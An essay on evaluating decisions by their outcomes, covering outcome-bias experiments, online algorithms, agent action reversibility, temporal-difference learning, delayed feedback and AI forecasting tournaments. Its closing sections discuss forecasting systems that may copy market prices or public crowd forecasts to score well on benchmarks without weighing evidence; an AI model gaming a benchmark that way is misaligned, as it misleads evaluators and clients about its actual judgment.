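In an experiment by Baron and Hershey, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man had died. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but those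 seven still gave better ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found larger effects, but each person saw only one outcome of a given decision and so had no earlier rating to repeat.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, the outcome of a decision conflicted with its quality. A fellow student drew a card from one of two decks, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the subject. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the "mystery" deck. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but it is a mistake after a red card. When the student mistakenly switched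 and won both draws, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student sensibly switched and lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes are sometimes good evidence. If an evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result may mean the decision maker ignored a warning. This matters most when people have a reason to misreport what they knew. A result can also correct the probabilities used for the next similar decision, as the cards from the mystery deck should have done. Punishing worse consequences more severely may also make sense, because the rule is clear and negligence is hard to prove. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, adds that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias.

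A log of everything an AI agent read before it acted removes much of the uncertainty about what it knew, but doesn't supply the probabilities. If the evaluator uses the agent's own probabilities, an agent that is wrongly 99% sure of success will seem to have been right to act. The evaluator has to estimate what the evidence supported, or use a proper scoring rule to check the agent's probabilities against outcomes over many cases. Outcomes are still needed to test the probabilities, but not to grade each decision.

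### Hindsight in the worst case

The averages above depend on knowing the probabilities. Computer scientists often have none when they study online algorithms, which must deal with each input before seeing the next. They ask instead how far an algorithm can fall behind hindsight on the least favourable input. For a problem about gains, the *competitive ratio* is the largest possible value of

(best gain in hindsight) / (gain of the algorithm).

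A ratio of 1 is perfect. For a problem about costs, the fraction is the other way up.

Someone selling a painting might receive offers one at a time and have to accept each at once or lose it. No offer will exceed 400, and a dealer will pay 100 if the seller has accepted nothing by the end. A good rule is to accept the first offer of 200 or more, which keeps the ratio of the highest offer to the sale price from exceeding 2. The ratio reaches 2 if the seller accepts 200 and someone then offers 400. If no offer reaches 200, the dealer pays 100 and the ratio is less than 2. No rule can guarantee a lower ratio without randomising, because a seller offered exactly 200 may accept it and then see an offer of 400, or decline it and get only the dealer's 100.

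Now suppose the seller may drop an accepted offer for a later one, free of charge, but only once. The best rule is to accept the first offer of at least 159 and exchange it for the first of at least 252. The steps from 100 to 159, to 252, to 400 are all increases of about 59%, so the ratio falls to 1.59. With n free changes, the same reasoning gives a ratio of (400/100)^(1/(n+2)):

| Free changes allowed | Prices at which to accept | Competitive ratio |
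|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 |
| One | 159, then 252 | 1.59 |
| Two | 141, then 200, then 283 | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | Any better offer | 1 |

Revision remains valuable even when the seller must pay for it. Suppose the seller pays 12.5% of the price of any deal they abandon, and switches only when a new offer is at least 50% higher. Each abandoned price is then at most two thirds of the next, so together the abandoned prices total less than twice the final price, and the fees total less than a quarter of it. The seller keeps at least 75% of the final price, and the best offer they passed up was below 150% of it, so the ratio never exceeds 2. This guarantee is the same as before, but it holds even with no upper limit on offers, a case in which no rule without revision can guarantee any ratio.

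The competitive ratio is useful when nobody can justify a probability, but it leaves out whatever the decision maker knows. A seller who has good reason to expect an offer of at least 350 nine times out of ten should hold out for it, which brings in at least 325 on average. That rule has a competitive ratio of 3.5, because an offer of 349 might be followed by nothing. The ratio also makes little sense when an act can cause a loss. In the opening example, the best result in hindsight is zero whenever the act would fail, and dividing zero by −100 does not usefully measure how bad the choice was.

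### Choosing when to answer

In early classification of time series, a system watches a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat, and has to decide what kind of case it is before the sequence ends. It chooses both the answer and the moment to give it. If it answers ŷ at time t and the truth is y, its cost is

C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t),

where C_m is the cost of an error and C_d is a cost of delay that grows with time. A good system estimates, at each step, what it would expect to pay by answering now or at every later step. It answers when now is the cheapest.

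Researchers had usually treated that answer as final. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, let the system change it for a price. They give the example of a car travelling at 120 km/h whose camera detects a dark shape 300 metres ahead. There is a small chance that it is an obstacle, so the car brakes. Within 100 metres the radar also works and finds nothing, and the car releases the brake. The cost of a sequence of answers is

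C_m(ŷ_last | y) + C_d(t_last) + the sum of C_cd over all changes,

where C_cd is the price of replacing one answer with another. Suppose an error costs 1, delay costs 0.1 over the full sequence, and a change costs 0.05. A system that answers wrongly a fifth of the way through pays 1.02 if it cannot revise. If it corrects itself three fifths of the way through, it pays 0.06 for delay and 0.05 for the change, or 0.11 in total.

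Achenchabe and colleagues prove that, when changing an answer carries a penalty, the best sequence in hindsight never contains a revision, because giving the final answer once, at the right time, always results in a lower total penalty. In the example, that total would be 0.06. An evaluator who compared every system with this standard would count each correction as a fault, even though correcting itself was the best thing the system could do once it had made the error.

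Achenchabe and colleagues compared three versions of one algorithm on 34 datasets. One version could not revise its answer, another could revise but ignored the penalty for doing so, and the third took that penalty into account. They allowed an answer at every 5% of a sequence's length and varied the penalties for delay and revision from 0.0001 to 1, against a penalty of 1 for an error. Revision could help only a little, because just 3% of first answers were worth revising when the delay penalty was 0.0025 over the full sequence, and 8% when it was ten times higher. Even so, both revising versions had significantly lower penalties than the fixed one over a wide range of settings, though they lost this advantage when the penalty for a revision exceeded about 0.1. The version that considered the revision penalty did significantly better than the one that ignored it in almost a third of the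 settings.

The formula penalizes a wrong first answer only for the later change and the delay. This suits a diagnosis that a doctor corrects before treatment starts. It is less suitable if someone acts on the first answer, as when a driver close behind the braking car swerves into another lane. The penalty for a change would then have to include the damage already done, which depends on the kind of action.

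### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. It covers the case where a user changes the request mid-task, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and some completed steps no longer fit.

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Cost if the step no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, searching the web | None |
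| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, then deleting it | The cost of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a remedy makes the result acceptable | Sending a correction, cancelling a booking for a fee | The cost of the remedy, always above zero |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of data | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

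(Programmers normally use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect done twice as done once.) The last column is what Zhai and colleagues call the irreversibility cost principle. They prove it directly from the definitions, so it organises the problem without adding a new fact about agents. They also describe a rule for handling a changed request, in which the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the change, keeps everything before that step, undoes or remedies what came after, and plans the rest again.

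They tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and publishing a report. In the main test, the model DeepSeek-V3 ran the agents, and a separate copy of it scored the results from 1 to 5. Over 1,008 runs, agents that followed the rule averaged 3.07 and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Agents that undid everything and started again discarded 11.41 steps and averaged 3.17, which is not a significant difference in score. Those that ignored the change averaged 1.99. Following the rule took more computation than restarting, about 137,000 tokens (units of text) per run against 117,000. The rule's benefit also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that followed the rule scored 2.07, while those that ignored the change scored 2.08.

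### Can better planning lower the cost?

Zhai and colleagues claim that a better planner or model cannot reduce the costs in the last two rows of the table, because these costs are properties of the available actions. This is correct once the agent has acted. For example, if it has booked a venue with a cancellation fee of 50, a better planner or model cannot reduce that fee.

Before the booking, however, a planner can affect whether anyone has to pay the cancellation cost. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the client will change the plan by Friday, so booking on Monday has an expected cancellation cost of 15. If waiting until Friday costs 8 on average, because someone else may take the venue, then waiting saves 7 on average. A planner can also choose an action that is easier to undo, such as asking the venue for a free hold or saving a message as a draft. How reversible an action is depends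 partly on what the agent did earlier. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, for example, unless the agent makes a backup first.

Zhai and colleagues partly concede this when they list ways to reduce the cost. Besides better tools, they mention restructuring the work to defer irreversible steps, which is a form of planning. Their formal results don't account for such planning. One result is that if a share ρ of the tools available for a task is idempotent or reversible, a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)n steps with unavoidable costs. This would follow if agents used every tool equally often, but an agent can have a tool for making irreversible payments and never use it.

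Zhai and colleagues' main experiment cannot settle the question, because the change of request always came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible step and always contradicted it. An agent that postponed the step would only have postponed the change. Two other results support planning. Agents that knew the final request from the start used the same tools, discarded nothing, needed no remedies and scored 3.79, so the loss depends on when the agent learns what the user wants as well as on its tools. In a separate test, which used a scripted stand-in for the language model, the researchers varied when the change arrived. A change that came before any compensable or irreversible step caused no loss. When it came after all of those steps, agents that followed the rule discarded 2.10 steps on average and those that restarted discarded 7.67. An agent that researches and drafts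 first, and commits late, is therefore more likely to receive a change of request while it can still adapt without loss. Whether language-model agents do hold back in this way has to be tested at the point of action.

Postponing a decision does not help if the error comes to light only once the decision is carried out. A client may not notice that a proposal mentions the wrong kind of dinner until it goes out to the guests. Waiting then produces no information, as in Charlier's case. The planner can still look for a less risky way to find the error, such as sending the proposal to one colleague before sending it to two hundred people.

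## Learning theory: training when outcomes arrive late

A mistake discovered months after a decision comes too late to change it, but developers can still use the result to train the system. Training adjusts a system's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, so that its forecasts move closer to some target. The target can be the outcome, but that may be a long way off, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 60% was a good forecast. *Temporal-difference learning* instead moves each forecast toward the system's next forecast on the same question.

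### Two targets for one forecast

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who estimates each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A temporal-difference method can raise its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's estimate. Training on the outcome has to wait until Saturday, then raises or lowers the forecast depending on whether it rained. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the temporal-difference idea in 1959, but Sutton supplied the first general theory.

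Let P_t be the forecast at step t and z the outcome (1 or 0). The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of each adjustment, and ∇P_t shows how P_t responds to a small change in each weight. The two rules for changing the weights are:

- outcome target: α × (z − P_t) × ∇P_t
- next-prediction target: α × (P_{t+1} − P_t) × ∇P_t

The second is the simplest temporal-difference rule. At the last step there is no next forecast, so the outcome takes its place. For agents that collect rewards along the way, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the target as r_t + γV(x_{t+1}), which is the reward just received plus a discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next situation.

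Suppose a system forecasts an event at 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.9, and the event fails to happen. If each forecast has its own weight and α is 0.1, the rules produce these changes:

| Forecast | Outcome target | New forecast | Next-prediction target | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Raising two forecasts of an event that didn't happen can be reasonable. One failure doesn't show that 0.5 was too high, and the system's later forecasts, which used more evidence, suggested that it was too low. The failure will eventually affect the earlier forecasts too, because the next time a question passes through the same three situations, the target for the second forecast will be 0.81 instead of 0.9. If such events kept failing to happen, all three forecasts would fall toward 0, starting with the last.

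Sutton also defined a range of rules between these two. The error in a forecast equals the sum of all the changes still to come, which for the first forecast is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5. His method, called TD(λ), shrinks each later change by a factor λ per step, so the first forecast moves in proportion to

0.2 + 0.2λ − 0.9λ².

This is −0.5 when λ = 1, as in outcome training, and +0.2 when λ = 0, as in the simplest temporal-difference rule. It is +0.075 when λ = 0.5.

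All of these rules need some outcomes. A system trained only on its own next forecasts could satisfy its training rule perfectly by answering 50% to every question, because each forecast would match the next.

### Sutton's random walk

Sutton compared the rules on a process whose true probabilities he could calculate. A walk starts in the middle of a row of seven states, labelled A to G. It moves left or right with equal chance and stops when it reaches either end. The system estimates the probability that the walk will end at G from each of the five inner states. The true probabilities, from B to F, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ. He measured the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the learned and true probabilities.

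In the first experiment, he repeated each training set until the weights stopped changing. The simplest temporal-difference rule had the lowest error, roughly 0.19, and outcome training had the highest, roughly 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01. These values come from an *Erratum* because the original article printed the wrong graph. A system that answered 50% in every state would have an error of 0.236, so the outcome-trained system learned almost nothing useful from ten walks.

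This result surprised people because outcome training, repeated in this way, minimizes error on the outcomes in the training set. Sutton attributes the result to outcome training fitting the random variation in those ten walks as well as the underlying pattern. He gives the example of a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. Outcome training would rate the unfamiliar position as a win. The temporal-difference rule would give it about a 10% chance of winning, which is a better estimate because the win depended on luck after the bad position.

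In a second experiment, Sutton showed each training set only once, started every forecast at 0.5, and used the best learning rate for each λ. Errors ranged from about 0.10 to 0.20. Outcome training was again the worst, but the best λ was now about 0.3. The simplest rule does worse here because it carries an outcome back only one state at a time. If the first walk goes through D, E and F to G, the rule changes the forecast for F and leaves D and E at 0.5. Sutton points out that working backwards through stored walks would remove this disadvantage.

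The random walk suits temporal-difference learning unusually well because the same five states recur constantly and the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state. Forecasting whether a particular government will fall this year has neither of these advantages.

### Why a later forecast can be the better target

In the earlier example, a forecast starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.9 or 0.3 on day 5. The average squared distance from 0.6 is 0.24 for the outcome and 0.09 for the day-5 forecast. The day-5 forecast is a less noisy training target because chance events after day 5 don't affect it. To estimate the right opening forecast with a standard error of 0.05, a trainer would need 96 outcomes or 36 calibrated day-5 forecasts, and the forecasts would be available five days sooner.

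However, averaging the day-5 forecasts has no advantage if the system learned them only from the outcomes of the same questions, because the result would be exactly the same as averaging those outcomes. The gain comes from other questions that reach the same intermediate situation by a different route.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain this with a company that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout. If 1,000 people see each version, 2% click through, and 10% of those buy something, each version produces about two sales. Estimating each version's sales rate directly gives a standard error of about 71% of the true rate. A temporal-difference method estimates the checkout's success rate from all 2,000 people who reached it, then multiplies this by each version's click rate, which reduces the standard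 error to about 23%.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the size of the gain depends on how much the paths overlap in this way. In a simulated process with 120 steps and five possible states at each step, temporal-difference learning made the mean squared error about five times smaller. The error in the estimated difference in value between two starting states was up to 100 times smaller, because errors in the shared later estimates cancel out. An agent needs this difference to choose between two actions. When paths met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, reach a compatible result for repeated rounds of training, where the variance of temporal-difference estimates eventually equals or falls below that of outcome averages.

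### How a biased forecast passes its bias back

A noisy target averages out over many questions, but a biased one does not. Suppose the system's day-5 forecasts are 0.95 and 0.35 when they should be 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.65, so the opening forecast will settle at 0.65 instead of 0.6, however many questions the system trains on. Over n questions, the expected squared errors of the two estimates are:

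- from outcomes: 0.24/n
- from biased day-5 forecasts: 0.09/n + 0.05²

The two are equal at n = 60. With fewer questions, the biased forecast is the better target because it is less noisy, and with more, the outcome is better. Pan and Schölkopf restate an older bound by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that has the same two parts. The error in an updated estimate is at most the sampling error plus the discount factor times the error in the later estimates. Forecasts of a single event have no discount, so the later forecast's full bias carries over to the earlier one.

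The bias may be temporary, since the last forecast trains on real outcomes. Once the day-5 forecasts fall to 0.9 and 0.3, the opening forecast will fall too. Sutton proved that the simplest rule converges on average to the correct probabilities if the next state depends only on the current one and the system can adjust its forecast for each state separately.

The bias can become permanent if the system treats different situations as the same. Suppose one of the 100 web pages promises a discount that the checkout doesn't honour. It attracts clicks from 4% of visitors, but only 1% of those buy. The temporal-difference method multiplies 4% by the general checkout rate of about 10% and estimates the page's sales rate at 0.4%, the highest of the 100, when the true rate of 0.04% is the lowest. Recording which page each customer came from would correct the error, but it would also remove the gain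 from pooling, because customers from different pages would no longer share a checkout state. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a system that learns its own representation should balance this bias against the gain from pooling. The same problem arises whenever a language model treats two news stories as similar.

### Systems that answer only once

A system that gives a single fixed forecast produces no later forecast to use as a training target. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a language model with one prediction per question and the eventual outcome as the only feedback. The trainer could take an intermediate target from elsewhere, such as a prediction market's price a week later, but the system would then also learn the market's biases. Trainers have strong reason to look for less noisy targets, since *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang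 and colleagues, 2025) lists noise in outcomes among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

A system that revises its answers produces intermediate targets, but its trainers need not use them. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates, each time with access to more news. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model on such sequences but score every forecast against the final outcome. This gives the model practice with different amounts of evidence, but chance in the outcome affects the scores of all the forecasts on a question. If a candidate narrowly loses an election, four forecasts of it do not provide four independent pieces of evidence that the candidate's chances were poor.

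### How much delay slows learning

While a system waits for an outcome, it usually has to keep making decisions. The theory of online learning measures the cost of this with *regret*, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned on the same sequence of events. If r_t(a) is the reward for choosing a at step t, and a_t is what the learner chose, the regret after n steps is

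R_n = max over a of Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t).

The learner can do badly at first and still succeed by this standard, as long as its average regret, R_n/n, shrinks toward zero.

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, studied a learner that receives each outcome late or has to make each prediction several steps ahead. If the delay is always τ steps, the best worst-case strategy is to run τ + 1 separate copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and use them in turn. Each copy then receives the result of its last decision before it has to make another. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most f(n), the combined regret is at most

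(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

Suppose an agent makes one decision a day, and its algorithm guarantees a regret of at most √n after n decisions when results arrive without delay. After 2,500 days the bound is 50, or 0.02 per decision. If each result arrives 24 days late, the agent needs 25 copies of the algorithm, each making 100 of the decisions. The bound rises to 25 × √100 = 250, or 0.1 per decision. Bringing it back to 0.02 per decision would take 62,500 decisions, 25 times as many.

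The worst case is severe because events might change only once every 25 days, so the agent would learn how one period had turned out only after the next had begun. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay does much less harm if outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Old results are then as informative as new ones, and delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

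For example, suppose an agent chooses each day between two search tools, one that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 50%. For one standard algorithm without delay, Joulani and colleagues' bound on the expected number of successes lost over 2,500 days, compared with always using the better tool, is about 314. This bound is loose, since always using the worse tool would lose only 500. A delay of 24 days adds at most 24 × 0.2 = 4.8, the expected loss from using the worse tool for 24 days before any results arrive. If the delays vary at random but average 24 days, they add at most about 14, because more results may be outstanding at once.

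These bounds help little if some outcomes take so long that the average delay is infinite. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays (2016)* covers a setting with no upper limit on delay, but it guarantees only that the learner will converge in the long run.

### When actions change the later data

The smaller, additive loss from delay depends on assumptions that an agent can easily break. Joulani and colleagues assume that the agent's choices don't affect later outcomes. An agent that buys from the same supplier every week may cause that supplier to raise its prices or a rival to close, so its old results no longer describe the choice it faces.

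They also assume that the length of a delay is unrelated to the outcome. The additive result covers cases where one supplier's outcomes arrive more slowly than another's, but not cases where bad outcomes arrive more slowly than good ones. A buyer may see at once that a delivery was on time but learn only months later that the parts were faulty. An agent that trained on the outcomes received so far would overrate the supplier.

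The multiplicative bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, as long as the delays don't depend on the agent's choices. But regret becomes a poor measure of performance when those choices affect what happens next. Suppose an agent makes a careless payment on the first day, and the bank blocks its account for the rest of the year. No strategy could earn anything on the remaining days as they actually occurred, so the agent's regret is low. The formula leaves out what a more careful agent could have earned with a working account.

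Temporal-difference learning can represent this kind of consequence if the system's description of its situation includes the blocked account. The low value of that situation then passes back to the payment that caused it. However, Pan and Schölkopf's analysis, like most such theory, assumes that the agent's way of choosing actions stays fixed while it learns. Suppose an agent asks a person to confirm unusual invoices, and so learns that they nearly always turn out well. If a developer removes that step to save time, the agent's estimate will be wrong immediately, but the outcomes that would correct it may take months to arrive.

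## Live tournaments: forecasts that close early against forecasts kept open

Live tournaments ask about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. The organisers still have to choose when to stop taking forecasts. Metaculus closes each question soon after opening it in its bot tournaments, now called FutureEval, but leaves questions open in the Metaculus Cup so that forecasters can revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute collects answers to a set of questions for its ForecastBench benchmark and scores them as the outcomes arrive. During 2026, AI systems reached or came close to the level of expert human forecasters in all three, but a good result means something different in each.

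### Ninety minutes to answer

The bot series began in the third quarter of 2024. Each morning Metaculus opened five to ten yes-or-no questions and closed them 24 hours later. It hid the crowd's forecast during that time and took a spot score at the close. Each bot had to submit its forecasts directly and explain them in a comment, which competitors could not read until the question closed. The rules also banned a "human in the loop". A bot's owner could not paste in answers, let their own opinion of a question affect the bot's forecast, or preview forecasts on open questions and then adjust the bot. Owners could still improve their bots during the tournament and test them on closed questions.

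By spring 2026 the forecasting window was much shorter. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament that opened a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. It had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus' own bots generally search for news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit a combination of the five answers. A bot has little reason to revise its forecast before the question closes, because little news arrives in 90 minutes.

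The human benchmark came from ten of Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, whom the platform selects for their accuracy and clear explanations. They answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored both groups at the close, so a Pro who came back near the end could use the same news as the bots, while a Pro who answered on the first day and never returned relied on news almost three days older.

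The difference in hours probably exaggerates the Pros' advantage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these tournaments.

### The bots' scores against the Pros

Metaculus combines each group's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two teams with a head-to-head score:

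100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened. Zero means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the bots say 70% and the Pros say 80%, the bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it does not. For the bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots with the best totals on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through lucky answers on the shared questions.

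| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 45% where the Pros said 55%. At −1.25 the difference is about 1%. Metaculus saw no clear trend over the first four seasons and thought the true figure could have been −15 throughout. The improvement of almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck with the questions probably doesn't explain it.

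The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams. The approximate interval in the table follows from that p-value. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good. Wilson also finds no significant change between the two seasons.

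In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The example above shows how this can happen. If the event's true probability is 75%, the Pros' 80% beats the bots' 70% on three questions out of four. Yet the average score is almost exactly zero, because the Pros lose more when the event doesn't happen than they gain when it does.

Individual bots did worse than the team. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best spring bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the forecast worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

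*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, points out that the Pros use language models too, so near-parity with them does not imply near-parity with people working unaided. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. The two teams may therefore have been giving more similar answers, perhaps partly because they used similar tools.

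### What early closing prevents and what it removes

Early closing makes it harder for bots to do well by waiting or copying. They cannot wait until a news report has nearly settled the question, and they cannot see the Pros' answers. Opening questions around the clock also gives owners less opportunity to help their bots. A bot could still copy, however, by looking up the crowd's opinion on the same or a similar question elsewhere. The 2024 rules allowed bots to use public forecasts from Metaculus or other platforms, and some questions came from tournaments for humans.

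Because every bot answers at nearly the same time, Metaculus can compare bots that differ in only one respect. In spring it ran eight models, each in a standard version and a version that did more reasoning before answering. The version with more reasoning scored better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, for example, it averaged 11.3 points against the other bots, while the standard version averaged 4.6. The eight results are not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions, but they are good evidence that extra reasoning improves a fixed forecast.

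The evidence on search is less consistent. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research setups. Forecasts made with the news service AskNews scored higher than those made without research, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites another live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. The value of search may depend on how often the answer, or someone else's forecast of it, is already online.

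When forecasts close early, a tournament also cannot test how a system responds to later news. One spring question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. If that question opened in January, a bot had to answer within 90 minutes, so a February report that the company had delayed its plans could not have affected its score.

A fixed forecast also makes technical mistakes permanent. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the developer of one leading bot attributed a loss of 80 points to a units error on one question and about 150 points to ten questions the bot missed. Other developers reported bots that mistook an open question for a resolved one and gave near-certain answers. If a question stays open for a month, the bot's owner can find such an error and limit the damage. There is almost no chance of that when the question is open for only 90 minutes at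 three in the morning, so a FutureEval score depends partly on how reliably the software runs.

As a precaution, developers can prevent a bot from giving very high or very low probabilities. In a survey of the fall 2025 tournament, 38% of winners said they did this, and they tended to score better than the other winners. The cap slightly reduces the reward for a confident correct answer, but it limits the loss from a misreading that nobody can correct.

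### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

FutureEval's questions cover the next few months. ForecastBench's questions have horizons from a week to ten years, and all have yes-or-no answers. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. ForecastBench's human baseline is a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

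A team submits its system's forecasts, and the institute scores them as the questions resolve. After about ten days, enough dataset questions have usually resolved for a preliminary ranking. The system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. Early rankings can shift, and the system's score can keep changing after it joins the leaderboard as slower questions resolve. This process differs from time-averaged scoring because the forecasts themselves stay the same.

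Superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). A linear extrapolation of the trend had models matching superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

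In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a final answer. It was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. For the overall comparison, the institute reports a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a superforecaster lead at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

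These p-values leave open the possibility that the systems are as good as superforecasters, but they don't establish it, because a small or noisy sample could produce the same result. The institute itself says "likely", and notes that the intervals overlap enough to fit parity better than an AI lead.

The comparison is also indirect, because the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and the current systems have answered different questions. The institute therefore adjusts the Brier scores for the difficulty of each question set, and it acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. *The Copier Line* reports that the superforecasters' adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, but their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to calculate it had moved. A reader comparing the index on two dates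 could mistake this for a decline in their accuracy.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in whether the parity claim holds, but most of its objections concern facts the institute does not dispute. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the claim compares improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company says discussion and revision are essential to how superforecasters work, and cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals.

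According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise had to answer many questions under severe time limits. On average, about eight of them forecast each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Developers now also know where the dataset questions come from and how those questions work, which the superforecasters did not know in advance.

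The superforecasters' lack of teamwork could make the comparison unfair even as a test of fixed forecasts. Cassi's system has one model review the reasoning of others, which is a kind of discussion, while the superforecasters' median only combined their final answers. Without updating, the comparison can still be a fair test of initial judgment if both sides answer once, since neither gets credit for revising. But a client couldn't use it to tell which side would provide better forecasts over the following six months.

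Good Judgment also objects that systems can copy market prices. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that the model gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. A market price already combines many traders' judgments and their latest revisions, so a system that copies it can get a good score on a fixed forecast without weighing any evidence. *The Copier Line* found that, on questions where forecasters were shown a market price, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench would have scored better by copying it, and none had demonstrably beaten it. This doesn't show that the leading systems copy. Good Judgment says that nobody has checked, but that it would be surprised if other entrants had not found the same shortcut.

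The company's example of better updating, a *Financial Times* test of forecasts for US interest-rate decisions, is less convincing. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and an AI system briefly fell below 90%. But the most confident forecaster looks best whenever the expected outcome occurs. It would take many meetings, including some with surprising results, to show that staying at 100% was good judgment.

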